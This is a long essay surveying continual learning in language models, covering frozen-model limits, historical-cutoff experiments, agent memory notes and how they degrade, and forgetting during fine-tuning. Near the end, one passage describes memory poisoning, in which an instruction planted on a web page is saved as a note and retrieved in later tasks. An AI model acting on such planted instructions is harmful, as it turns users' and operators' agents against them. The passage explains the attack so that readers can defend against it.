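He concedes that in-context learning can imitate a few weight updates. So a frozen model might match what a group of brilliant people could work out in a minute, but not what they could work out in a hundred years.

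Some researchers say they have built frozen models that learn from their context. In a method called algorithm distillation, a transformer trains on records of another program's learning, and then seems to learn in its context. Byrnes objects that the transformer may have picked up the other program's tricks rather than its way of learning. If you watch a friend take an hour to beat a monster in a video game, and then beat it yourself in five minutes, you have learned the monster's weak point, not how to find it. A reader of his post offered a chart as a counterexample, but later agreed that it didn't show whether the transformer had beaten the best play in its training data. To test this, Byrnes suggests cutting off the records well before the other program reaches its best and seeing whether the transformer improves beyond that point.

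Another reader tried something similar on a very small scale, with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. The network was trained to imitate a standard rule for choosing between slot machines over 50 turns. With its weights frozen, it kept learning up to turn 100, so it ran a learning algorithm for longer than it had in training. But the rule only requires storing a count and an average for each machine, which is far less than a program that reshapes a whole network would require.

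### Linear algebra from a textbook

In Byrnes's main thought experiment, developers train a model from scratch on text that contains no linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices) and nothing derived from it. They then freeze the model, put one or more linear algebra textbooks into its context, and ask it hard questions that the books don't answer directly, so that it has to build on the ideas. Nobody has run this experiment, but Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail.

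The concepts depend on one another. A matrix is a grid of numbers that turns one list of numbers into another. An eigenvector of a matrix is a list that the matrix only stretches or shrinks. For instance, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns (1, 1) into (3, 3), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector. A reader who doesn't know how a matrix acts on a list can't understand the definition of an eigenvector, and textbooks soon use five or six such terms in one sentence.

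A student gets through this in weeks or months because her brain changes as she studies and the early chapters start to make sense. Byrnes thinks her notes play a minor part in her learning. If she could send them back to herself before the course, her earlier self would still have to do the studying. He expects a frozen model to do no better with the notes of Arthur Cayley, who developed the algebra of matrices in the nineteenth century.

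### What fixed depth means

A transformer produces each token by sending vectors up through a fixed stack of layers, which is called a forward pass. Let h(t, ℓ) be the vector at position t in the text after layer ℓ, with h(t, 0) standing for the token itself. Then

h(t, ℓ) = F_ℓ( h(1, ℓ−1), h(2, ℓ−1), …, h(t, ℓ−1) )

where F_ℓ is the calculation that layer ℓ performs. Each layer can use what the layer below it has worked out, at the same position or an earlier one. Nothing goes from a higher layer back to a lower one. In a model with L layers, a chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before can therefore be at most L layers long. A longer context gives the model more to work on side by side, but it doesn't lengthen the chain.

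Suppose the context contains a = 3, b = a + 4, c = 2b and d = c − 5, and suppose that a layer can work out a value only when the layer below has supplied the value it depends on:

| After layer | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | unknown | unknown |
| 2 | 7 | 14 | unknown |
| 3 | 7 | 14 | 9 |

A model with two layers can't compute d in one pass. But real layers are less restricted than this. A layer might combine the last two definitions into d = 2b − 5 before the model has a value for b, which saves a step. So we can't tell from the number of layers how many new concepts a model can build on one another in one pass. Byrnes's argument also needs the claim that linear algebra has too many levels for such shortcuts to be enough, which he supports with intuition rather than a count.

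He says each pass meets the textbook "with fresh eyes". That is slightly too strong, because the computer keeps the vectors it calculated for the textbook. But layer 10 of a new pass can use only what the first nine layers computed from the text. If a model with L layers needs k of them to form a usable idea of an eigenvector from the text, it has L − k layers left to use that idea. Training on linear algebra would make k small.

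### Reasoning as extra depth

A commenter named Alex replied that a model doesn't have to answer in one pass. It can write out its reasoning, and each token it writes becomes input to the first layer on the next pass. The two-layer model above could write "c = 14", and then it would need only one layer to get d = 9. Over T tokens, the longest possible chain grows from L steps to about T × L.

Byrnes answered that the reasoning the model has written so far is just more textbook material. The books probably already contain good explanations of eigenvectors, and if the model can't understand those within one pass, he sees no reason why it should understand its own. Another reader added that very little information gets back to the bottom layers, because each pass calculates vectors with thousands of entries but returns only one token, which carries at most about 17 bits if there are 100,000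 possible tokens.

My toy example's arithmetic would mislead here if taken too far, because the model already understands the number 14 from its training.

An intermediate result helps only if the model can write it in terms that its early layers process quickly. This is possible for some concepts in linear algebra. For example, anyone who can multiply and add can check that the matrix above stretches (1, 1) to three times its length, without the word "eigenvector". But the number of statements needed grows quickly with each level of concepts. If every concept rests on three simpler ones, a concept six levels up unpacks into 3⁶ = 729 basic statements. A model can write that many, but to find a new theorem it would have to unpack many concepts at once and see which statements matter.

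So fixed depth makes the task harder but not impossible. Byrnes accepts that a model could in principle emulate any computer step by step in its context without understanding the result, but he dismisses this as unrealistic. His real disagreement with Alex is about k. Byrnes says no text could explain eigenvectors within a single pass to a model that hadn't been trained on linear algebra. Alex thinks reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, try several of them, and detect when one hasn't worked. Alex also grants that current models are bad at this and that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to teach it, and ended the exchange a little less confident. The proof that context acts like a temporary change of weights doesn't support either position, because it doesn't show which changes a text can produce.

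### Models whose knowledge stops in 1930

Researchers have to run such experiments on a model trained from scratch on old text. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that asking a current model to behave as if its knowledge ended earlier does not reliably remove what it learned about later events.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report the best-known result in *Introducing talkie*. Their model, talkie, has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, so it should know nothing of digital computers. They gave talkie and smaller models of the same kind a few Python programs as examples, then asked for new programs, with 100 attempts at each problem. These models did far worse than models of the same design trained on web text, which includes code, but they improved slowly as they got bigger.

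All the correct programs were single lines or small changes to an example. In the most interesting case, the context included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the decoder. It copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but with 100 attempts a model could also find a one-character change by luck.

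This is roughly what Byrnes would predict, but it doesn't strongly support him. The models saw example programs without a textbook explaining programming, and the test didn't involve the long reasoning that Alex's reply depends on. The models were also weak for reasons unrelated to being frozen. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to 70%.

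Keeping later knowledge out is difficult too. Talkie learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany from misdated documents and modern introductions that the filters missed. Its developers also used Claude, a current model, to grade its answers during its conversational training, which could let in more later knowledge. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 7.24 billion weights, trained on 54 billion tokens with a cutoff of 1913. Its developers took more care over conversational training, restricting the answers they used to words from the historical sources.

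Neither model can stand in for the one in Byrnes's experiment, because linear algebra is older than both cutoffs. A cutoff before Cayley's work would leave much less text. Levine and colleagues estimate that even with a 1930 cutoff, the surviving text would support a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is far behind current models. If such a model failed to learn from a textbook, it would be hard to tell whether frozen weights or general weakness caused the failure. Filtering linear algebra out of modern text would avoid that problem, but the filter would have to catch all of it, including its many uses in physics, statistics and computing.

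*Nothing from Something* (2026) is a smaller experiment that tests whether models trained on arithmetic with positive digits can extend it to zero. Models first trained on language needed about half as much example data to reach the same accuracy as models without that training. Existing knowledge therefore reduces the data needed to learn a new concept. This gives some support to Alex's side, though linear algebra involves dozens of interdependent concepts rather than just one.

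### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has proposed a harder test. Zhang (2026) reports in China's *Science and Technology Daily* that in February 2026 Hassabis suggested training a model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could rediscover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Cheng (2026), writing for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, instead gives the cutoff as 1901 and the target as Einstein's papers of 1905. Hassabis means it as a test of general intelligence, which he now expects within two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'It's Soon'*.

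Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried something close to it. Zhang describes how Hla trained a model on text from before 1900, then gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Hla also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, an important step towards general relativity. One of the model's outputs described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of a light quantum. But the model mostly failed, producing plausible physics for the period that didn't explain how the phenomena were related.

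Zahavy (2026), of Google DeepMind, predicts this kind of failure in *LLMs can't jump*. He argues that language models can generalise from data and derive consequences from axioms, but lack a way to form new axioms when data are scarce, as they were for general relativity. He accepts that a modern model could plausibly do the derivations if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions. That doesn't contradict Byrnes, because a modern model already has the necessary mathematics in its weights.

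Zahavy's obstacle might remain even if the weights could change. Zhang also reports an experiment in which Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gave a model of orbital mechanics many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravitation. The model produced a different, incorrect law for each system. It had learned something from the data, but not the single concept that explained all of it.

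If a model passed the 1911 test with its weights fixed, that would be strong evidence against Byrnes's argument, because the model would have had to build a new concept in its context and keep using it. Failure would be only weak evidence for his argument, since almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too. Researchers could test the argument more directly by giving the same model Einstein's finished papers and asking for the exact description of gravity around a star, which Karl Schwarzschild worked out within weeks of Einstein completing general relativity. This would be easier because the model would have to learn from the papers and build on them, but not come up with the theory itself.

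### New concepts in AI mathematics

Byrnes offers some indirect evidence from existing models. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, which makes sense if models mainly use concepts they learned in training. He also says mathematicians seem to agree that language models, despite their achievements, have not produced useful new conceptual frameworks.

Later evidence has weakened that last remark, at least in its broadest form. In May 2026 an AI disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed 80 years earlier. Zhang quotes Mullainathan as calling this a real conceptual advance, because the AI introduced some small new abstractions and did not rely on brute search. If its weights were fixed during the work, it created and used new concepts within its context, which is hard to explain on Byrnes's view. But Mullainathan adds that the AI was still combining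 ideas from the existing literature. Adding a few small abstractions to familiar mathematics is also much less than building a whole subject from nothing.

The same standard should apply to the AI proofs of late 2026. A proof of a famous conjecture may be long and ingenious yet use only known concepts, so the conjecture's fame is weak evidence that the proof contains a new one. Better evidence would be a definition that appears nowhere in the earlier literature, that the proof depends on, and that mathematicians go on to use for other problems.

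### An experiment that would decide it

The linear algebra experiment could settle much of this if researchers ran it with the right comparisons. They would train a strong model on modern text without linear algebra, then use reinforcement learning to train it to learn other unfamiliar subjects from textbooks. Without that second step, a failure to learn linear algebra from context wouldn't count against Alex's argument. One copy of the model would stay frozen, with the linear algebra books in its context and no limit on its reasoning. A second copy would train on the same books. Both would then answer questions ranging from ones that need a single new concept to ones that need a long chain of them.

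Byrnes should expect the frozen copy to do worse as the chains get longer, and extra reasoning to make little difference. If its score on the hardest questions kept rising with more reasoning until it matched the trained copy, he would be wrong about fixed depth. If it levelled off well below the trained copy, he would be right that reading is no substitute for changing the weights, at least for a model of that size. If both copies failed, freezing would not be the main problem, and researchers would need a better way to train on textbooks before they could test his claim.

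## Whether notes keep helping as they pile up

Even if a frozen model can't master a new subject by reading about it, an agent might still get better at a job by saving lessons as it works. After a year it could have thousands of lessons, some of them wrong, outdated or almost identical. The case for notes is much weaker if performance peaks after a few dozen lessons and then falls.

### From a task to a note and back

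Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, describe a note system that IBM uses in its products. In one example, an assistant tried to submit an expense claim before converting the receipt, an image in HEIC format, and ended up calling the submission tool twice. A system of this kind turns such a mistake into a note and uses it later as follows:

1. The harness records the whole attempt, including each action, its result and, if known, whether the task succeeded.
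2. A model summarises the transcript in one to three short lessons, such as "convert unsupported receipts before submitting a claim".
3. The harness indexes each lesson, usually with an embedding, a list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
4. When a new task arrives, the harness searches for lessons with similar embeddings. IBM's system compares the new task with the task that each lesson came from.
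5. The harness inserts the lessons it finds into the context, and the model starts work.
6. From time to time, a model revises the notes by merging duplicates, correcting mistakes or deleting old entries.

On a later claim with a TIFF receipt, the assistant retrieved the lesson, converted the file to PDF and submitted the claim once.

Besides full transcripts and short lessons, an agent can save programs. The Minecraft agent Voyager saves skills as code, which it can test before saving and combine into larger skills. But *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a saved procedure may work only with a particular version of a tool.

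### Getting worse at solved problems

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested what happens when a model keeps revising its lessons. They used puzzles of the ARC-AGI type, in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without notes. The model then went through the same puzzles repeatedly, updating its notes after each one with the correct solution in front of it. After ten rounds it solved only 52.6% of them. When it wrote its notes from all 19 solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the notes. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share of puzzles that the model failed, but the results show that this is roughly the share it still solved.)

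The starting score of 100% may exaggerate the fall, because a model doesn't always solve a puzzle it has solved before. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test ten times with 33 puzzles. Without notes, GPT-5.4 solved each puzzle at least once, but its average score was 58.5%. With notes, the average was 55.1% after one round and 38.5% after ten, when it failed 13 of the puzzles in all ten runs. That is still a large decline, even though the notes were based on correct solutions.

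The same thing happened on other tasks. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, an agent scored 0.64 with notes drawn from 8 examples but 0.20 with notes from 128, which was no better than with no notes. One saved procedure led the agent to keep clicking through pages of results instead of buying anything, and deleting that procedure improved the success rate.

Zhang and colleagues also let four models manage their own notes, with full freedom to inspect, rewrite and delete them. These are the percentages of puzzles solved:

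| Model | Without notes | Best score with notes | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

We should expect some decline from the best score by chance, since the best of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one. Comparing the final score with the score without notes avoids this problem. By that measure, two models ended up worse, one ended up the same, and Claude Sonnet 5 ended up better.

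### Why the errors compound

At each update, the model reads its current notes and some new experience, then writes a new version of the notes. The next update starts from that version, so a detail that one rewrite drops is missing from all later ones. Suppose each rewrite preserves 95% of the useful details. After n rewrites, the share that remains is

0.95ⁿ

which is about 60% after ten rewrites and 8% after fifty. A model that went back to the original transcripts each time would lose only 5%.

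Rewriting notes also introduces mistakes. In a simulated household, some tasks involved putting an object somewhere, and others involved cleaning it first. As the model kept condensing its experience, its lessons lost the conditions that distinguished these tasks and began to mislead the agent. When the model later rewrites its notes, it may treat the faulty lesson as established and interpret new experience to fit it.

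Zhang and colleagues separated these effects by restricting what GPT-5.4 could do at each update:

| What the model could do | Puzzles solved after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Read and rewrite old notes | 43.2% |
| Read old notes and add new ones | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Add new notes without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the transcripts and write no lessons | 76.6% |

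Forbidding rewriting raised the score by only 7 points, and then hiding the old notes raised it by another 20. So although the researchers call rewriting the most damaging single step, the influence of earlier notes on new ones seems to matter at least as much. The first summary also loses something, since even the best set of lessons did worse than the transcripts. This fits Asawa and colleagues' finding that plain transcripts beat dedicated memory systems.

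Repeated rewriting doesn't always do visible harm. In *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), an agent rewrote its text memory ten nights in a row. Its recall varied between 59% and 89% for questions one to ten nights old, with no downward trend, although a size limit removed about 52 details. But recalling a fact is easier than applying a lesson to a new puzzle, where a missing condition can lead to the wrong answer.

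### More notes, fewer rewrites

Zhang and colleagues' experiments mostly increase the number of notes and rewrites together. Jayaram and colleagues come closer to varying the number of notes alone. They collected 290 lessons from DeepSeek-V3.2's attempts at practice tasks and merged only near-duplicates, which left 191. Most of these lessons each came from a single attempt. They then tested the model on 168 other tasks in AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated email, payment and similar apps.

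DeepSeek completed 79.8% of the tasks without notes, 85.7% with the 47 lessons that had come up more than once, and 89.3% with all 191. It scored 82.7% when a model condensed all the lessons into twelve rules, so most of the benefit came from lessons that a summary would probably leave out. A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, rose from 39.9% to 51.2% with all 199 of its own lessons, but reached 55.4% with about 29 selected ones. Too many notes can therefore lower a model's score, even when rewriting hasn't damaged them.

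These were fixed collections from a short period of practice, so the results don't show what happens after years of work. *MemGuard* (2026) reports that an agent accumulating notes with ReasoningBank over a stream of tasks gradually overtook the same agent without notes.

Choosing the right notes is harder than finding similar ones. In the AppWorld tests, the similarity between a task and its retrieved lessons averaged 0.463 where the notes helped and 0.468 where they hurt. A lesson that comes up often isn't reliably helpful either. Several attempts had produced the rule that an agent reading a long list should keep going until a page has fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the app returned five items at a time by default, so the agent stopped after the first page and failed a task it had previously solved.

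One remedy is to let the agent check a lesson against the experience it came from. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, examined 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three without notes. A language model acting as judge traced 52% of these failures to a note the agent had followed. The researchers then linked each lesson to its original transcript so that the agent could look up what had happened. Across eight sets of tasks, the average score was 79.5% without notes, 87.0% with lessons alone and 90.2% with linked lessons. On tasks it usually solved, the agent failed 9.7% of the time without notes and 4.5% with linked lessons.

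### Notes that are out of date

A note that was correct when an agent wrote it can later become wrong. In Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues' *TEPA* (2026), the tool that works for a given kind of task changes partway through, without warning. During this reversal, a system that kept using all its old notes succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 31% for a system with no memory and 95% for one that withdrew contradicted notes.

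That system counts how often later experience has supported a note (s) and how often it has conflicted with it (f), and estimates the note's reliability as

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

The system withdraws a note when the estimate falls below 0.3, but a note with 20 successes would need 49 conflicts to fall that far. The system therefore also checks recent results, and can withdraw the same note after three failures in a row. It archives withdrawn notes in case the old conditions return.

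The 21% is not evidence about how language models behave, because a scripted program chose the actions. The test shows what happens to an agent that trusts its notes after the world has changed. Zhou and colleagues give a condition under which this makes memory harmful. If ξ is the chance of retrieving an outdated note, η the chance that the agent follows it, and b the benefit from notes that are still correct, then the agent does worse than it would without memory when

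ξη > b

For a real model, η depends heavily on what else is in the context. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, tested Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion weights. When the context contained only an outdated value, the models acted on it at least 92% of the time. When the context also contained the current value from an authoritative source, the largest model always ignored a plain outdated note, but always followed one that the researchers had made to look newer than the current value. Larger models may do better, but a wrong date is hard for any reader to detect.

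Correcting a note may not fix the conclusions already drawn from it. If a database agent has used old prices to conclude that headphones cost more than guitars, that conclusion can remain in its notes after someone updates the prices. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, found that models answered 90.7% of questions correctly when a source fact had been corrected but an outdated conclusion remained, and 99.6% when the conclusion was removed too. To find such conclusions, a system has to record which notes each one relied on. A language model asked to do this recorded only about half of the notes that conclusions in the longest chains depended on, directly or indirectly, but that was enough to find at least 95% of the conclusions that had become wrong.

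### Learning from ordinary feedback

The strongest evidence that a frozen agent can keep improving at realistic work comes from *Learning on the Job*, a July 2026 study by a company that makes a memory system. Agents handled each of 97 simulated banking requests four times and could search about 700 policy documents throughout. After each conversation, some agents learned only whether they had succeeded. Others also received the correct sequence of actions if they had failed. They then wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that" for later use.

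| Model | No notes | Notes after a verdict | Notes after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | not tested | 39.7% |

These averages include the first attempt at each request, when the agents had little information to work from. With corrections, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 26 of the 97 requests on its first attempt and 48 on its fourth. Corrections also helped Mistral Large eventually solve 22 requests that it had never solved without notes, compared with only five when it learned from verdicts alone, which carry much less information.

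The system also protected its notes from some of the damage that Zhang and colleagues found. Agents wrote one rule per conversation, had to copy important values exactly, and could not weaken a rule that a correction had verified. But four attempts at each request are too few to show that these precautions would work indefinitely.

The main weakness is that the gains came from repeating the same requests. Every agent attempted all 97 requests once before repeating any, so by the later requests, an agent with notes already had rules from most of the others. If those rules had taught it something general about banking, it should have done better on its first attempts than the agent without notes, but there was no clear improvement with either model. The researchers suggest this is because each request depends on its own rule. If so, the test could hardly have detected more general learning.

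The agents did more than replay saved answers, because the simulated customer behaved differently each time and the agent had to recognise when a rule applied. Mistral Large also did better with notes written by Claude Sonnet 5, reaching 28.9%, than with its own. However, the study ran each condition only once, and its feedback was always accurate, unlike most customer feedback.

Companies report much larger gains from similar products. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), the legal AI company Harvey found that its agents completed about six times as many tasks in its tests. Without details of those tests, we cannot tell how much of the gain came from general lessons and how much from fixing a few recurring faults.

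### Reading, deleting and poisoning notes

Notes let people inspect what an agent has learned. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes notes stored as files, with a log of which agent and session wrote each one. A developer can restore an earlier version, delete sensitive content from the history, or give agents read-only access to a company-wide collection. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a process that reorganises notes into a new collection and leaves the old one untouched, so a developer can compare the two and discard the new one. The process also rereads past transcripts, which could help it recover details lost from the existing notes.

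But people can't carefully read thousands of notes, and a harmful one may look sensible. The rule about reading long lists would probably have passed a quick review. Deleting a note may not be enough either, because the same information may survive in a transcript, a duplicate or a conclusion drawn from it.

Anyone who can influence what an agent saves can also influence its later work. A malicious instruction on a web page normally leaves the context when the session ends. But if the agent saves it as a fact or a preference, the harness may retrieve it during an unrelated task. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports the security company Forcepoint's warning that this could happen weeks later. By then the user may have no reason to connect the agent's behaviour with the original page. If several agents share their notes, one poisoned session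 can affect all of them.

If the system records where each note came from, an operator who discovers the attack can find and remove everything that session wrote. But merging notes can destroy this record. Jayaram and colleagues found that an early version of IBM's system silently dropped the record of where notes came from when it combined duplicates. A planted claim could then end up inside a general rule, with nothing to show that it came from a stranger's web page.

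## Whether experience can be written into weights without damage

A lesson trained into a model's weights doesn't have to be found among thousands of notes, but the same weights also hold everything else the model can do.

### Why new training overwrites old abilities

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on the 17 single-digit addition sums that involve a one until it got them all right, then on the 17 that involve a two. After a single round of training on the second set, it could no longer answer the sums with a one properly. Even its answer to 2 + 1, which was in both sets, got worse at first. In another experiment, a network easily learned two lists of pairs when it trained on both together, but learning the second list after the first erased the first.

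This happens because a network uses the same weights for many tasks. Take a model with only two weights, w₁ and w₂, which responds to an input (x₁, x₂) with

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

A model with two weights outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In task A, the input (1, 1) should give 2, and the weights (1, 1) achieve this. In task B, the input (1, 0) should give 3. Training on B alone raises w₁ from 1 to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because x₂ is zero. The model now outputs 4 on task A. The weights (3, −1) would have solved both tasks, so the model had enough capacity. Training did not reach that solution because none of the examples came from task A.

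Hou and colleagues describe several classical remedies. Replay mixes old examples with the new ones, which here would lead to (3, −1). Other methods change the weights only in directions that don't affect old answers. For example, raising w₁ while lowering w₂ by the same amount never changes the answer to task A, and from (1, 1) this also leads to (3, −1). Engineers can also reserve separate weights for each task, or penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks.

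These remedies are harder to apply to a language model, whose earlier "tasks" include most of what people do with text. Hou and colleagues report that knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all decline as fine-tuning continues, and that among models with one to seven billion weights, the larger ones declined more steeply. Some of the lost performance is recoverable, since a model may still have the knowledge but no longer apply it to the task. Freezing the lowest layers largely prevents this failure.

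### Networks that stop learning

Long training can also leave a network unable to learn new things, whether or not it remembers the old ones. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) with thousands of small image tasks. A network might first learn to tell cats from houses, then stop signs from school buses, with 1,200 training pictures for each task. The networks classified up to 88% of new pictures correctly on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did little or no better than a simple linear model, even though the tasks had not become harder.

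Many of the networks' units, the artificial neurons, had become inactive or nearly identical to one another. Sutton's group proposed a remedy called continual backpropagation, which adds a step to the usual training method. It keeps a running estimate u of how much each unit contributes:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w_out|

Here h is the unit's output and w_out are the weights that connect it to the next layer. The algorithm occasionally resets the unit with the lowest u, giving it new random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so that at first it doesn't affect the network's answers. The zero outgoing weights also make its u zero, so the algorithm protects it from another reset for a set number of updates. In one network, a layer of 512 units had about one reset every 200 updates.

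With this change, networks kept learning over thousands of tasks. A simple penalty on large weights also helped in many cases. But continual backpropagation doesn't guarantee that a network will keep its old skills. Its running estimate of each unit's usefulness mostly reflects the last few hundred updates, so it could reset a unit that matters only for a rare task.

Dohare and colleagues did not test large language models, because a systematic study would have cost too much. They note that the problem may not appear over a small number of tasks. Developers who fine-tune a model a few times may therefore never see it, even though it might affect a model that trained on its experience every night for years.

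### A matrix of scores

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, introduced a standard way to measure forgetting. After each stage of training, researchers test the model on every task, including those still to come. R(i, j) is the score on task j after stage i. With invented scores for three tasks, the results might be:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
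| Before training | 40 | 35 | 30 |
| After stage 1 | 80 | 41 | 32 |
| After stage 2 | 71 | 70 | 38 |
| After stage 3 | 60 | 66 | 75 |

Backward transfer is the average change in earlier tasks between the stage that taught them and the end. For T tasks it is

(1/(T − 1)) Σ [R(T, j) − R(j, j)]

where j runs from 1 to T − 1. Here task 1 falls from 80 to 60 and task 2 from 70 to 66, so backward transfer is (−20 − 4)/2 = −12. A positive value would mean that later training had improved earlier skills.

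Forward transfer measures how much earlier training helps with a task before the model has trained on it. With b(j) for the score on task j before any training, it is

(1/(T − 1)) Σ [R(j − 1, j) − b(j)]

where j now runs from 2 to T. In the table this is (6 + 8)/2 = 7.

Backward transfer means little without the scores on new tasks, because a model that never learns anything has a backward transfer of zero. It is also an average, so it can hide a severe loss in one task. For a language model, the matrix needs extra columns for abilities the model had before the sequence began, since its users usually care about these most.

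Practising a new task for longer can make forgetting worse. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a network on a series of tasks with rotated handwritten digits. With ordinary training, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 8 percentage points as the network learned later ones if it made one pass through each task's examples, and by 40 points if it made five. Their method saves some old examples and blocks any update that would increase the error on them. With one pass, it raised accuracy on earlier tasks by 5 points.

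### Copying answers or checking attempts

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers by making each token of them more likely. It can change all the weights. A cheaper option is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, a common way to make the adapters mentioned earlier. It leaves a grid of weights W alone and adds the product of two much thinner grids:

W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B and A together contain 65,536, or 1/256 as many. An adapter this small takes little storage, but it can still damage old abilities while it is active. In the two-weight model, an adapter that added 2 to w₁ would spoil task A just as ordinary training did.

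Reinforcement learning requires a way to check the model's answers, rather than examples for it to copy. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model attempts the same problem several times and a program scores each attempt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from that problem.

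Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning by training dozens of versions of a model with three billion weights on mathematics, science questions and tool use. When both methods had reached the same skill on a new task, the versions trained by reinforcement learning had kept their other abilities almost intact, while the fine-tuned ones had lost a good deal. The researchers' explanation is that most problems have many acceptable answers, and reinforcement learning strengthens ones the model already gives occasionally, so the model stays close to where it started. Fine-tuning on answers written by someone else can move it much further away.

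They measured this distance with KL divergence, comparing the model's probabilities on the new task before and after training. A curve based on this distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in language models. In the image experiment, they could also calculate which correct labels would move the network least. Fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so the short distance seems to protect old abilities, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

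*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. But its analysis of a simplified case shows that the order can reverse if the starting model's answers are all of one kind. In practice, reinforcement learning can also only strengthen what the model sometimes does. For example, a database agent that never tries dividing an electronics price by 100 can't learn to do so from rewards.

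### Learning from a better-informed copy

Self-distillation is meant to teach such things while keeping the model close to its original state. It uses one model as both teacher and student, as Fang and colleagues did with facts about users. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) instead gave the teacher an expert's worked example and trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities for each token of the student's own answer.

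This depends on the teacher using the example well. On a set of tool-use problems, the model solved 42% without examples and 100% with a suitable one in its context. The teacher's answers also diverged from the original model's about half as much as a fine-tuned copy's did (a KL divergence of 0.68 against 1.26). When Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model this way on three skills in turn, it kept each skill while learning the next. With supervised fine-tuning, the model got worse at each skill as soon as training on the next one began.

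In a related method called SDPO, the teacher receives feedback on the student's attempt or other helpful information. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that after training on a coding task, SDPO struck a better balance between learning and forgetting than GRPO. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, found the opposite when they trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in sequence. At first, SDPO raised the score on competition mathematics from 32.7% to 56.4%, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. By the end of the sequence, SDPO's mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, far below where it had started. GRPO finished above its starting point in every category.

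Wang and colleagues think the trouble comes from training on every token. A score for the whole answer gives little information, but it doesn't reward the teacher's odd phrasing or unnecessary checks. SDPO can reinforce these habits many times within one answer. If the system keeps updating the teacher from the student, the habits can feed back into the teacher. In a separate test on mathematics alone, updating the teacher only every ten steps, rather than continuously, raised the score from 34% to 55%.

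These results show that success on one new task is weak evidence of success on a longer sequence. They don't refute the experiment with three skills, since it used different tasks and its teacher had expert examples.

### Changing only some weights, or only briefly

Sparse memory layers are meant to reduce interference by giving a model a very large table of trainable entries and using only a few for each input. Training on new material can then change only the entries that this material uses heavily and other text rarely uses. In the two-weight model, this would be like giving the tasks the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that neither task depends on the other's weight. But related skills probably should share some weights, because otherwise learning one would never help with another.

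Doc-to-LoRA avoids a separate training run for each document by first training a second network on many documents to produce adapters. Given a new document, this network calculates an adapter in one go, and the language model should then answer roughly as if the document were in its context. Each update is fast, but a user with a thousand documents still needs a way to combine the adapters or choose between them.

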